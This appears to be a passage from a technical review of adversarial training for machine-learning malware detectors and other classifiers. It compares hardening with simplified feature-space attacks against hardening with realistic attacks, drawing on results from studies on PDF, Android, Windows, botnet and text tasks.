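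Many malware researchers write the constraints themselves. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) bases its lists of permitted changes on industry documentation, earlier studies and the way each dataset represents files. The attacker may add or remove features in two Android datasets, but may only add them in SLEIPNIR, a Windows dataset on which attacks were less effective. The add-only restriction comes from how SLEIPNIR's developers extracted the features, so it isn't evidence that real attackers can't remove things from Windows programs.

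Results also depend on when the attack applies the domain constraints. *MalProtect* (2023) tried three generic attacks on an adversarially trained malware detector and reversed every forbidden change afterward. None of the three ever evaded the detector, because they had relied on changes that were then reversed. An attack designed for malware evaded it more than 80% of the time. A tester who ran only the generic attacks would have reported that the detector was robust, so the attack has to apply the constraints during its search, as the version by Tong and colleagues does.

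Constraints that relate features to each other take more work to write down. A box constraint can't express them because it treats each feature separately. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) found that almost no earlier attack on tabular models supported them.

Another option is to derive the constraints from the edits an attacker can make to the code. *REPLICANT* describes adversarial training as minimizing the loss over a set Δ(x) of admissible changes to each sample x. In the problem-space attacks it discusses, each code transformation has a known effect on the features. If researchers build Δ(x) from these transformations, they don't need to guess which feature vectors are valid, but the model covers only the transformations they have thought of.

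### Constraints learned from data

Software can also infer constraints from examples. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) uses formal logic to learn relationships between features, and its attacks had limited success under those constraints. This suggested that constraints make a model more robust. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, dispute that conclusion. Their attack, which is better suited to tabular data, succeeded 87.6% of the time under the same kind of learned constraints, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier work. At least part of the apparent robustness therefore came from a weak attack.

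CaFA learns denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that cannot all hold. In a phishing detector, for example, a web page can't have both 100% empty links and 20% external links. Ben-Tov and colleagues allow a small rate of violations in the training data, so that a few malformed records don't eliminate a useful constraint. Their attack first searches for a feature vector that evades the classifier, then uses a logic solver to make it satisfy the constraints while trying to keep it evasive.

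Domain constraints are complete to the extent that real samples satisfy them, and sound to the extent that unrealistic samples violate them. A claim of robustness depends mainly on completeness, and a claim of vulnerability mainly on soundness.

Rules learned this way describe which objects can exist, but not whether a modified object is still malicious. A PDF that has lost its malicious script can satisfy every rule, because harmless PDFs satisfy them too. The sandbox procedure for conserved features directly tests whether the malicious behavior remains, so the two methods could complement each other.

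The most detailed evidence that learned constraints improve hardening comes from Android. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that retraining on feature-space attacks did not make an Android detector robust enough against real attacks. In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for features that occur together in real apps. For instance, an app that uses Android's interface for sending text messages also needs permission to send them. Their simulated attacker can only add features, and with each one it must also add every feature perfectly correlated with it and at least one from a group of strongly related features.

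The software forms these groups by treating features as points in a network, where the correlation between two features is the strength of the link between them. A path is as strong as its weakest link, and each feature joins the group it can reach by the strongest path.

*Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (Bostani, 2025) gives the full results. The table covers a linear version of the DREBIN detector retrained on different kinds of evasive examples. The test applied Pierazzi and colleagues' code-transplanting attack, with all its pieces of code available, to 500 malicious apps.

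| Examples used for retraining | Number | Retraining time | Robustness to the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors without learned constraints | 500 | 187 seconds | 14.8% |
| Vectors with learned constraints | 500 | 224 seconds | 20.8% |
| Vectors without learned constraints | About 10,000 | 952 seconds | 37.4% |
| Vectors with learned constraints | About 10,000 | 1,559 seconds | 82.9% |
| Real modified apps | 500 | 110,543 seconds | 5.0% |

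Accuracy on ordinary apps was 96.6 or 96.7% in every case. With 500 examples, the constraints added only 6 percentage points, but with about 10,000 they added more than 45. The paper's headline improvement of 77.9% is the difference between the 82.9% and 5.0% in the last two rows, so it compares 10,000 vectors with 500 apps. The apps also contained only some of the pieces of code that the attacker could use in the test. However, the comparison does reflect how much longer the apps take to make. Each modified app took about 221 seconds, so 10,000 would take nearly 26 days, while each constrained vector took 0.44 seconds. For DREBIN's large feature set, calculating the correlations beforehand took more than ten additional hours.

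Learned constraints also made four neural-network detectors more robust. When the real attack could change only a limited number of features, the constraints raised robustness by 9.3 percentage points for a DREBIN network, 34.5 for DroidAPIMiner, 20.0 for RAMDA and 8.1 for R-PackDroid. R-PackDroid uses counts instead of binary features, so the software used regression to estimate suitable values for the added features. Even with the constraints, R-PackDroid withstood the attack only 28.5% of the time.

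The learned rules only partly separate realistic changes from unrealistic ones. On average, 73.8% of the features that the real attack added satisfied the rules, compared with 44.6% for an unconstrained feature-space attack. The rules therefore exclude some changes that a real attacker can make. Bostani expects them to work less well for detectors that use raw bytes or instruction sequences, where features have fewer meaningful relationships. On Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that even a constrained feature-space attack did not help harden detectors.

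Relationships between features can also change over time. The DREBIN network trained with learned constraints withstood 92.7% of attacks on older apps and 80.2% on apps released between 2020 and 2022, which was still above the 73.2% for the network trained without the constraints. Its accuracy on unmodified apps fell from 96.3% to 85.2%, while the undefended network's fell from 96.4% to 89.1%.

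## Whether robustness to one real attack extends to others

The robustness figures for the four PDF detectors all come from one real attack, EvadeML. Any attack that produces a working file the detector misses proves a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less, because each attack can make only some of a file's working variants. In the six-feature example, a tool that can add only objects c and d can lower the malware's score only to 1.5, so the original detector always catches it, but the detector fails against a tool that can add all four.

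A detector can also withstand an attack that it wasn't designed to resist. Binary PDFrate stopped EvadeML on all 100 seeds without any hardening. Li and colleagues found something similar on Windows, where MalGuise succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv, a well-known detector, but only 13% of the time against their own undefended detector. They suggest that their detector's image-recognition network is largely insensitive to small local changes, which gives the attack little information to guide its search.

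The hardened copies may also have learned to recognize objects from the three harmless PDFs that EvadeML draws on. If so, an attacker with other files might evade them almost as easily as before hardening.

### Hardening against one attack and testing against five others

Tong and colleagues therefore ran a second protocol, in which they hardened a detector against one attack and then tested it against a collection of others. They say that the hardening attack generalizes if the detector withstands all or most of the collection. The hardening attack can be real or simplified, so they could directly compare copies of the detector hardened with EvadeML to copies hardened in feature space.

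The feature-space copies of SL2013, Hidost and binary PDFrate were hardened against the attack that does not change conserved features. Real-valued PDFrate has no defined conserved features, so its copy was hardened against the unconstrained attack. For binary PDFrate, the original model was used in place of the EvadeML-hardened copy.

The five further attacks differ in what the attacker knows:

- **Mimicry.** The attacker knows the detector's features and makes a malicious PDF resemble a harmless one. The attack tries 30 harmless PDFs for each seed and keeps the variant with the best score.
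- **Mimicry+.** This version imitates the 30 PDFs that the detector itself rates as most harmless. It also discards broken variants before choosing the best one, so a broken favorite can't cost the attacker a seed.
- **MalGAN.** The attacker knows the features but sees only the detector's decisions. One neural network learns to imitate the detector, and another learns which features to add so that malware looks benign.
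- **Reverse mimicry.** The attacker knows nothing about the detector and hides a malicious script in a harmless document. The test used the 376 published files that still worked in the sandbox.
- **The custom attack.** The attacker needs no access to the trained model. The attack disguises certain keywords so that PDFrate's research copy, Mimicus, fails to count them. Tong and colleagues designed it to defeat a classifier that uses only conserved features.

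The table summarizes the results. Percentages are evasion robustness.

| Attack | Detectors tested | Hardened with EvadeML | Hardened in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Both PDFrate versions | Little affected | Robust |
| Mimicry+ | Both PDFrate versions | Real-valued version largely evaded, binary version less so | Robust |
| MalGAN | SL2013, Hidost, binary PDFrate | 0% in most cases | 100% |
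| Reverse mimicry | All four | Badly defeated in most cases | Weaknesses remain in SL2013 and Hidost |
| Custom attack | Both PDFrate versions | 30% for the real-valued version | 100% for the real-valued version, 98% for the binary version |

Testing a classifier against an attack that can make more kinds of edits does not replace testing it against other attacks. EvadeML is in some ways the most powerful of these attacks, since it can delete and replace objects as well as insert them. Yet most copies that withstood it on at least 96% of seeds fell to 0% against MalGAN, which only adds features.

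Detectors that used only conserved features also failed. The custom attack reduced binary PDFrate's version to 0%, and reverse mimicry evaded such detectors on a substantial share of files. SL2013 and Hidost record only common structural paths, and the scripts in the reverse mimicry files are at paths outside that list. If the injection changes no other feature, the file has the same feature vector as the harmless document that hosts it. Retraining cannot then separate the two, so a detector can catch the malicious file only by also flagging the harmless one.

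Tong and colleagues acknowledge that structural detectors may be inherently hard to harden for this reason. This fits poorly with their broader claim that feature-space hardening gives "uniformly high robustness" to the other attacks. The constrained copies did not solve the problem, though they did better than the detectors limited to conserved features, by nearly 20% for Hidost.

### How much credit the abstract model deserves

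Tong and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained against feature-space attacks generalize better than those trained against a specific real attack, provided that conserved features tie the feature-space model to the domain. Their results support this for the classifiers they trained, but the comparison favored the feature-space ones in several ways.

The most extreme result comes from MalGAN, which outputs feature vectors that nobody turned into PDFs. Some of those vectors may not correspond to any file. For example, a PDF can't contain a structural path without also containing the paths that lead to it, but an attack that switches on features separately can add the path alone. The 0% figures therefore show that the EvadeML-hardened copies misclassify certain vectors, but real files might have evaded them less often. The 100% figures are better evidence about real files. Adding objects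 to a PDF also only adds features to its vector, so allowing impossible vectors only gave the attacker more options.

MalGAN also resembles the attack used to train the constrained copies. That attack could add any non-conserved feature at a small penalty, so the training already covered most of the changes that MalGAN can make. The EvadeML-hardened copies were trained on a much narrower range of additions, so a test on vectors with arbitrary added features is closer to the feature-space copies' training.

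The amount of training material may also have differed. Tong and colleagues describe the limit of 40 retraining seeds as a change they made for EvadeML. If the feature-space attack instead ran on all 5,586 malicious training files, the copies retrained against it learned from far more examples. Part of their advantage could then come from having more examples, as in Bostani's comparison of 10,000 vectors with 500 modified apps.

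The false positives of the feature-space copies further complicate the comparison, most of all for real-valued PDFrate, which scored 100% against the custom attack. They especially affect the results for reverse mimicry, because its files are mostly harmless content. The constrained Hidost copy flagged 5% of harmless Contagio files. A detector that flags 5% of the host documents will catch roughly 5% of the attack files, even if it doesn't respond to the script.

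Li and colleagues reduce this problem by setting every model's threshold for the same false positive rate on a shared set of harmless files, then attacking only malware that all nine models detect. This tests the models on the same files at comparable settings, but the sample is smaller and easier to detect. In one month, only 54 malicious programs qualified at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

The custom attack is the best evidence for the abstract approach. It removes conserved features from the vector while the payload still works, and the constrained training attack was designed on the assumption that this was impossible. The custom attack's vectors therefore fall outside the set B that the constrained copy trained on, and theory gives no reason to expect robustness there. The copy still withstood the attack 98% of the time, so it must have learned to use other signs of malware. The unconstrained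 copy of binary PDFrate, which had trained against attacks that could remove conserved features, scored 100%.

### Attacks that respond to the defense

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs or tunes against the particular defense under test. Evaluators ask for adaptive attacks because real attackers can react to a new detector. Tong and colleagues build this reaction into their own formal model, in which the defender moves first and chooses the classifier h that solves

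maximize u(h; O(h; D)).

Here D is the data, O(h; D) is the set of evasive examples the attacker produces against the classifier h, and u measures how well h does on them. Since O depends on h, every change to the classifier should lead to a new attack, and a fixed collection of files doesn't capture that dependence.

The five further attacks vary in how much they adapt to the detector. MalGAN learns from the target detector's decisions, and Mimicry+ uses the detector's scores to choose which documents to imitate. The reverse mimicry files existed before the hardened models did, and the custom attack disguises the same keywords regardless of the model. Unlike EvadeML, none of the five repeatedly edits a real file, queries the hardened detector and tries again. The constrained copies withstood EvadeML on 87 to 100% of seeds, but the evidence that they are robust to an adaptive search on working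 files still comes from that one attack.

Old evasive files are a weak test because they often fail against models they weren't made for. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) modified Windows programs to evade one of three detectors, then tried them on the other two. The detectors were a neural network that reads raw bytes, a random forest, and a tool that compares file fingerprints. Programs made to evade any one detector were generally poor at evading the others. A hardened detector is also a different model from the original. If it stops files that evaded the original, its decision boundary has moved, but new evasions may be just as easy to find.

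The difference can be very large. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested PAD-SMA, an Android defense that combines a malware detector with a second model that looks for signs of tampering. They used the same attack algorithm in two ways. In the oblivious version, the attacker ignores the second model and tries only to make the malware detector answer "benign". In the adaptive version, the attacker looks for a vector x′ that minimizes

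L(x′) + C·M(x′),

where L is low when the malware detector labels x′ benign, M is low when the second model sees nothing suspicious, and C balances the two goals. The attack also tries to keep the number of changed features small.

The oblivious attack evaded PAD-SMA 3.32% of the time. The malware detector failed on every example in that test, but the second model caught nearly all of them. The adaptive attack, which took the second model into account, evaded PAD-SMA 94.56% of the time.

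An attacker who knows the defense can still fail to evade it if the search is poor. In earlier tests, 15 gradient-based attacks succeeded against PAD-SMA less than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi criticize such tests for running too few steps and using the same settings against every defense. When they gave each attack 10,000 steps and tuned it to the model, seven adaptive attacks succeeded against PAD-SMA between 36.82% and 94.56% of the time. Another defense, AT-MaxMA, withstood one of the seven about two thirds of the time and another only 3% of the time, so an evaluator who ran only the first would have reported a fairly robust detector.

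All these attacks work on feature vectors, so the 94.56% is not a success rate for real apps. It still refutes the earlier robustness figure, which also came from feature vectors. The defenses also raised more false alarms. PAD-SMA flagged 10.43% of harmless apps when it treated suspicious apps as malware, compared with 3.13% for the undefended network.

### Several attacks on newer detectors

Recent work on Windows and Android malware only partly repeats the PDF pattern. Rullo comes closest, having retrained MalConv with 50 synthetic examples per malware family, which were generated in the network's internal representation and matched no actual program. He then tested the retrained models on programs that 11 attack techniques had modified to evade the original MalConv. The retrained models detected 1,886 of 1,961, or 96%.

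The result has the same weaknesses as the PDF experiment. The attacks targeted the original model, and nobody re-ran them against the retrained models or used a sandbox to confirm that the modified programs still worked. The false positive rate also rose from under 1% to between 1 and 8%, depending on the family. The test had no counterpart to the EvadeML-hardened copies, so it can't show whether synthetic examples generalize better than real ones.

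Li and colleagues provide a counterexample, which shows that an abstract attack model doesn't necessarily generalize. Their feature-space hardening gave no reliable protection against MalGuise or even against a stronger version of the same feature-space attack. One model trained against pixel changes of up to 2/255 held that attack to a 3.2% success rate, but the attack succeeded 75.9% of the time when the limit rose to 8/255.

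*REPLICANT* suggests that the variety of training examples may matter more. It compares two attacks that insert pieces of harmless code into Android malware. The greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues picks the pieces that lower the detector's score most, while the other attack learns by trial and error which piece to add next. Both can use the same pieces of code and have full access to the hardened detector, so the tests are adaptive and differ only in how the attacks search. The researchers calculate how each insertion changes the features instead of building every app.

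They hardened seven detectors for 15 rounds with each attack. The table gives average attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

| Hardened with | Success of the greedy attack | Success of the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| Learned attack | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Testing a detector only against the attack used to harden it could be very misleading. After hardening with the greedy attack, a random forest let through only 7.8% of that attack's attempts but 77.4% of the learned attack's. Hardening with the learned attack generalized much better on average, although one detector still let through 51.2% of the greedy attack's attempts. It also reduced performance on ordinary apps more. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after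 hardening with the greedy attack, and 74.8 after hardening with the learned attack.

The researchers attribute the better generalization to more varied training examples. The greedy attack reuses a small set of code pieces, while the learned attack produces many different evasions during its training, and the detector learns from all of them. The same explanation could apply to the PDF results, because EvadeML uses a small set of edits and inserted objects, while the feature-space attack could change almost any feature. Retraining with EvadeML on more seeds and more harmless documents would help show whether the detectors retrained with it failed because the attack was real or because its examples were too similar.

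Hardening a detector against varied uses of one set of edits can still leave it vulnerable to other edits. In another experiment, *REPLICANT* hardened detectors using only half the available code pieces. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half and 91.3% of the time when it could use them all. The attack and the detectors were otherwise the same, so an evaluation would miss this weakness if it tried several attacks but limited them all to the edits used in training.

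## Evidence from text, network and software detectors

The PDF experiments used one file format and one learning algorithm. Dyrmishi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on three unrelated tasks: classifying short texts, detecting botnet traffic and detecting Windows malware. For each task, they hardened one copy of a model with unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, and another copy with the same number of realistic ones. They then tested both copies with a realistic attack.

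### Three tasks with three outcomes

The text model was DistilBERT, a small language model trained separately on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, tweets labeled offensive or not, and AG News articles. DeepWordBug, an attack that takes little compute, changes characters in important words, so that "poorly executed comedy" becomes "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler, the realistic attack, substitutes words of similar meaning and might produce "faintly executed comedy". The tests used TextFooler and another synonym attack, PWWS.

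The botnet detector was a neural network that classified features of network traffic. PGD was the low-compute attack, and FENCE was the realistic one. FENCE finds the feature with the most influence on the score, changes it, and then adjusts every related feature so that the known equations between them still hold.

The Windows detector was a random forest. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits program files with a genetic algorithm and runs each variant in a sandbox. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of attacked examples that a model still classifies correctly. The recovered share is calculated as in the PDF experiment, and the malware row uses PGD as the simplified attack.

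| Data | Test attack | Not hardened | Hardened with cheap examples | Hardened with realistic examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% | 0.48 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% | 0.31 |
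| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% | 0.36 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% | 0.24 |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% | 0.56 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% | 0.12 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% | 0.03 |

On Rotten Tomatoes, training on simplified examples raised robustness against the PWWS attack by 7.35 percentage points, while training on realistic examples raised it by 15.29. PWWS gives the fairer comparison for text because neither copy of the classifier was trained on it. The copy trained on realistic examples had seen TextFooler attacks in training, which gives it an advantage when TextFooler is the test. On all three datasets, the simplified examples achieved a smaller share of the realistic examples' gain against TextFooler than against PWWS.

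The botnet result is strongest for Neris, where the original model classified ordinary traffic well (AUC 0.975) but failed against every attack. The Rbot model had an AUC of only 0.635, so its robustness is weak evidence about detectors that anyone would use. Hardening with PGD reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than hardening with FENCE did. On Virut, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.788 with PGD and to 0.719 with FENCE.

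On Windows malware, training on PGD examples improved robustness by 0.58 points, compared with 18.99 for AIMED. The test had about 1,069 malicious files, so PGD's gain amounts to roughly six files and could easily be chance. Raising the number of simplified-attack examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference. Training the text models on DeepWordBug for 20 rounds instead of five didn't close the gap there either.

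### What counts as unrealistic

The easily generated examples were unrealistic in different ways. DeepWordBug produces real text that anyone could post, so it isn't a feature-space attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues class it as unrealistic because a proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.31% of TextFooler's. The text results therefore concern text that is implausible but possible, and someone posting an offensive tweet may not mind a misspelling.

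In the botnet experiment, the target attack, FENCE, was a constrained feature-space attack. All of its examples satisfied the written constraints, and none of PGD's did. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat FENCE as realistic because its vectors can in principle be converted back into traffic, but their reported test used the vectors themselves. Both attacks also followed the gradients of the same kind of network, with the same limit on l_2 distance. The perfect result shows that an unconstrained feature-space attack can substitute for a constrained one, which is a weaker finding than protection against edited traffic.

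The malware experiment shows that hardening a classifier with examples that satisfy constraints can still fail to improve its robustness. Besides PGD, Dyrmishi and colleagues tried MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that searches for evasive feature vectors under written rules. One rule requires a program's total number of imported functions to be consistent with the individual import features that are switched on. All of MoEvA2's examples satisfied the rules, compared with 2% from a version without constraints and none from PGD. Yet hardening with MoEvA2 lowered robust accuracy by 0.50 points, and hardening with the unconstrained version lowered it by 0.90.

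One likely reason is that MoEvA2 changed only features that describe how often each byte value occurs, perhaps because the rules for these are easier to satisfy. AIMED changed both these and many features that record imported functions. Another possible reason is the size limit, which the researchers set at 0.1 for MoEvA2. This was enough to produce evasions but probably kept them much closer to the original files than AIMED's variants were. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the limit, and the same rules might work better with a larger limit.

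PGD was also at a disadvantage because it needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't provide. The researchers therefore used it to attack a neural network of similar accuracy and retrained the forest on the resulting examples, some of which may never have fooled the forest. MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients, so this disadvantage cannot explain its failure.

### Predicting when cheap examples will help

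To explain the different outcomes, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the two kinds of attack moved each example. They measured direction by cosine similarity. If u is the change made by the cheap attack and v the change made by the realistic one, then

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

It is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For distance, the researchers defined "aggressiveness" as

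aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, x_nn),

where D is Euclidean distance, x is the original example and x̂ its adversarial version. The reference point, x_nn, is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A malicious file with an aggressiveness of 0.5 has moved half as far as the nearest correctly classified benign file. For text, the calculation uses the model's internal representation of each sentence.

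| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.31–0.48 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 0.03 |

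Direction clearly separates malware from the other two tasks, but neither direction nor distance explains why hardening worked better for botnets than for text. On Neris, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD, and the recovered share was still 1. On the tweets, the two attacks were nearly identical in direction and distance, yet hardening with the simplified attack delivered at most about a third of the gain. Based on these two measures alone, hardening should have worked better on the tweets than on Neris.

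For text, the researchers add a third explanation, that TextFooler's examples are more spread out and reach areas that DeepWordBug's don't. On positive film reviews, TextFooler's dispersion score is 71.7% higher. However, the score is the sum of the examples' distances from a central point, so having more successful examples also raises it, even if they are no more spread out.

Whether robustness carries over may also depend on which features the attacks change. In the botnet data, PGD changed every feature it could, while FENCE concentrated on a few. Both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 the most, so a model that learns not to rely on low or high values of that feature can resist both attacks. On malware, the realistic attack relied partly on features that MoEvA2 did not change.

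At least one of the published distance figures for malware is wrong. MoEvA2's aggressiveness is listed with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629.34, which is impossible for a sample of this size because aggressiveness can't be negative. The standard deviation may belong to AIMED, whose own is listed as 0. If so, a few extreme files could account for most of AIMED's average of 42.26.

Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule. Dyrmishi's later summary, *From Testing to Defenses*, acknowledges that each task used one model design, one hardening method and one set of features, and that the findings may not extend to others. The measures could still be useful as an early check. Before spending time on hardening, a developer with a few dozen realistic examples could compare their direction with that of an attack that needs little compute, and treat a low similarity as a warning.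 A high similarity would justify a trial, but it wouldn't be enough to claim robustness.

### The price of realistic examples

Realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as simplified ones. The difference was small for text, where TextFooler took 0.7 seconds and DeepWordBug 0.15. FENCE took about eight times as long as PGD. On malware, AIMED took 22,650 times as long as PGD, and generating the 1,500 AIMED examples one after another would take about 19 hours.

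Constraints can cancel out most of the time saved by working with vectors. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED, so its 6,000 examples required about 60 hours of computing, three times as much as the 1,500 AIMED examples that did help.

The largest potential saving in computation was therefore on the task where hardening with unrealistic examples failed. For text, realistic examples took less than five times as much computation and gave 1.8 to 8 times the gain, so there was little reason to choose unrealistic ones. The botnet experiment was the only one in which unrealistic examples saved substantial computation and still gave the full benefit. These figures exclude labor, and an expert must write the rules for MoEvA2, whereas PGD is available in standard software libraries.

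### Hardening Android detectors

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) varied many of the factors that Dyrmishi and colleagues had held fixed. They hardened linear models, decision trees and neural networks, using two sets of Android features. The simplified attacks were PGD and JSMA, and JSMA usually produces less confident evasions than PGD. The realistic attacks were the code-transplanting attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which requires full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which does not.

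They measure the benefit of hardening as

relative robustness = 100 × (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v),

where R_h is the hardened model's robustness and R_v the original's, both in percent. Unlike the recovered share, this compares the gain with perfect robustness, so nobody has to train a second copy on realistic examples. The drawback is that a low value could mean either a poor proxy or a detector that no attack would harden well.

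For a neural network with DREBIN features, training on the simplified attack, JSMA, was the better choice overall. It gained 59.3% against the code-transplanting attack, close to the 63.6% gained by training on that attack itself, for a recovered share of 0.93. Against EvadeDroid, the JSMA-trained copy gained 48.4%, while the copy trained on transplanted code gained only 0.3%. That second copy resembles the PDF copies that withstood EvadeML but failed against MalGAN, except that EvadeDroid modified apps.

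The result depends heavily on the feature set. The second set, RAMDA, is much smaller and denser than DREBIN. With RAMDA features, hardening with EvadeDroid examples protected a neural network and a decision tree well against both real attacks. Hardening a linear model the same way improved its robustness to transplanted code by 31.7% with RAMDA features, but by only 0.5% with DREBIN features. Bostani and colleagues suggest that in a small feature space, an attack that searches blindly may explore more weak spots than one that follows gradients. They therefore warn against assuming that the attacker with the most knowledge is the worst case.

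Training on unrealistic adversarial examples made linear models less accurate on ordinary apps. The F1 score of a linear DREBIN model fell from 86.1 to 72.6 with PGD and 82.5 with JSMA, but only to 85.1 with transplanted code. With RAMDA features, PGD lowered it from 71.3 to 51.8. Neural networks lost very little in any of these cases. Linear models probably lost more because unrealistic vectors can fall among those of harmless apps, and a linear model cannot curve its boundary around them.

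Bostani and colleagues also dispute the claim that more easily generated examples don't help. In their tests, neural networks often became more robust as the share of adversarial examples in training grew. Bostani's work on learned constraints found a similar pattern, with robustness rising sharply between 500 and about 10,000 vectors. These findings may be compatible with those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, who found no benefit from extra malware examples when the first 1,500 had not helped. The Android examples, by contrast, were already useful in small numbers. Still, the Android results contradict the broader claim by Dyrmishi and colleagues that a larger budget has negligible effect.

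Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed during training and during the real attack. They concluded that robustness depends mainly on how well the two sets of changes match, and less on how smooth the decision boundary is. Their real attacks could change only as many features as the training limit allowed (50 for the DREBIN network above), so the figures don't cover an attacker who inserts more code.

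Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) also examine hardening. Their paper, a journal version of the one by Pierazzi and colleagues, adds adversarial training of the Android detectors under several scenarios. Bostani and colleagues cite it among studies that found that realizable examples improve robustness while preserving accuracy on ordinary apps. In Bostani and colleagues' own results, realizable examples also preserved accuracy, but they improved robustness only for some combinations of model, features and attack.

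Hardening may not last if developers later update the detector with ordinary malware. *REPLICANT* followed hardened Android detectors over three years of new apps. Without updates, an attack trained at the start succeeded 0.1% of the time on average, but the detectors' F1 score averaged only 29.5. Monthly updates raised the F1 score to 47.9 and the attack's success rate to 19.4%. Adding fresh evasive examples to each update kept the success rate at 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0. These attacks did not adapt to the updates, so the rates are useful for comparing the methods but probably understate the risk.

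### A competition with both kinds of attack

A simplified test could still be useful for choosing between detectors if it ranked them correctly, even if its percentages were wrong. The Android competition held at a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning provides direct evidence on this, because it tested some detectors against both an attack on vectors and an attack on apps. *DeepTrust*, the paper on the winner of the vector track, gives results for five detectors on 1,250 malicious apps.

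Both attacks use genetic algorithms to search for changes that lower the detector's score. One adds or removes features, though it can't remove certain types. The other injects material from harmless apps or disguises parts of the malware, and keeps an edit only if the app can still be rebuilt without errors. This is a weaker check than running the app and confirming its behavior.

| Detector | Detection without attack | Vector attack, up to 25 changes | Vector attack, up to 100 changes | App attack, up to 100 changes |
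|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

SVM-CB is a linear detector that limits the weights of features whose meaning drifts over time. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from successive batches of apps and is trained to match its previous version where that version was right. DeepTrust's developers ran the app track's evaluation on it, though it was not an official entrant.

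The vector attack with 100 changes underestimated every detector's robustness but correctly identified the best and worst detectors. Its main ranking error was placing C-PCT fourth, when C-PCT came second against modified apps. A buyer choosing between Sec-SVM and C-PCT on the vector results would have picked Sec-SVM, which caught only a third as many of the modified apps as C-PCT.

DeepTrust's own result is encouraging for feature-space hardening, since attacks on real apps reduced the number of malicious apps it caught by just eight. The system combines two neural networks trained on altered feature vectors, one more heavily hardened than the other. If the more hardened network confidently labels an app as malware, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the system uses the other network's score if that network also labels the app as malware or if the app looks unusual. In all remaining cases,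 it uses the more hardened network's score.

But the design may also have interfered with this attack. The score can come from either network, so an edit that helps against one may appear to have no effect. The developers regard this as a strength. An attacker who knew the design could target the two networks separately, as the adaptive attack on PAD-SMA targeted both of its parts. The competition also had no copy of DeepTrust hardened on real apps, so the recovered share can't be calculated.

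### Measuring whether two tests rank detectors alike

Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement between two rankings as one number:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of detectors and d is the difference between a detector's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

In the competition, C-PCT's rank differs by two places, Sec-SVM's and SVM-CB's by one each, and the others' by none. The squared differences sum to 6, which gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.70. With only five detectors, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. The vector attack with 25 changes matches the competition's ranking more closely, with a ρ of 0.90, because it puts C-PCT third. Raising the limit on changes made the vector attack a harsher test but did not make its ranking more accurate.

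To show that a simplified attack ranks detectors reliably, researchers would need to test many more detectors, perhaps 20 or more, with different models and features. They would have to set each detector to the same false positive rate and run both the simplified and the realistic attack on the same malware. They should also repeat the tests, since the ranking is unreliable if the differences between detectors are smaller than the random variation. The set should include detectors hardened against the simplified attack, because hardening may improve their results on that attack more than it improves their real robustness.

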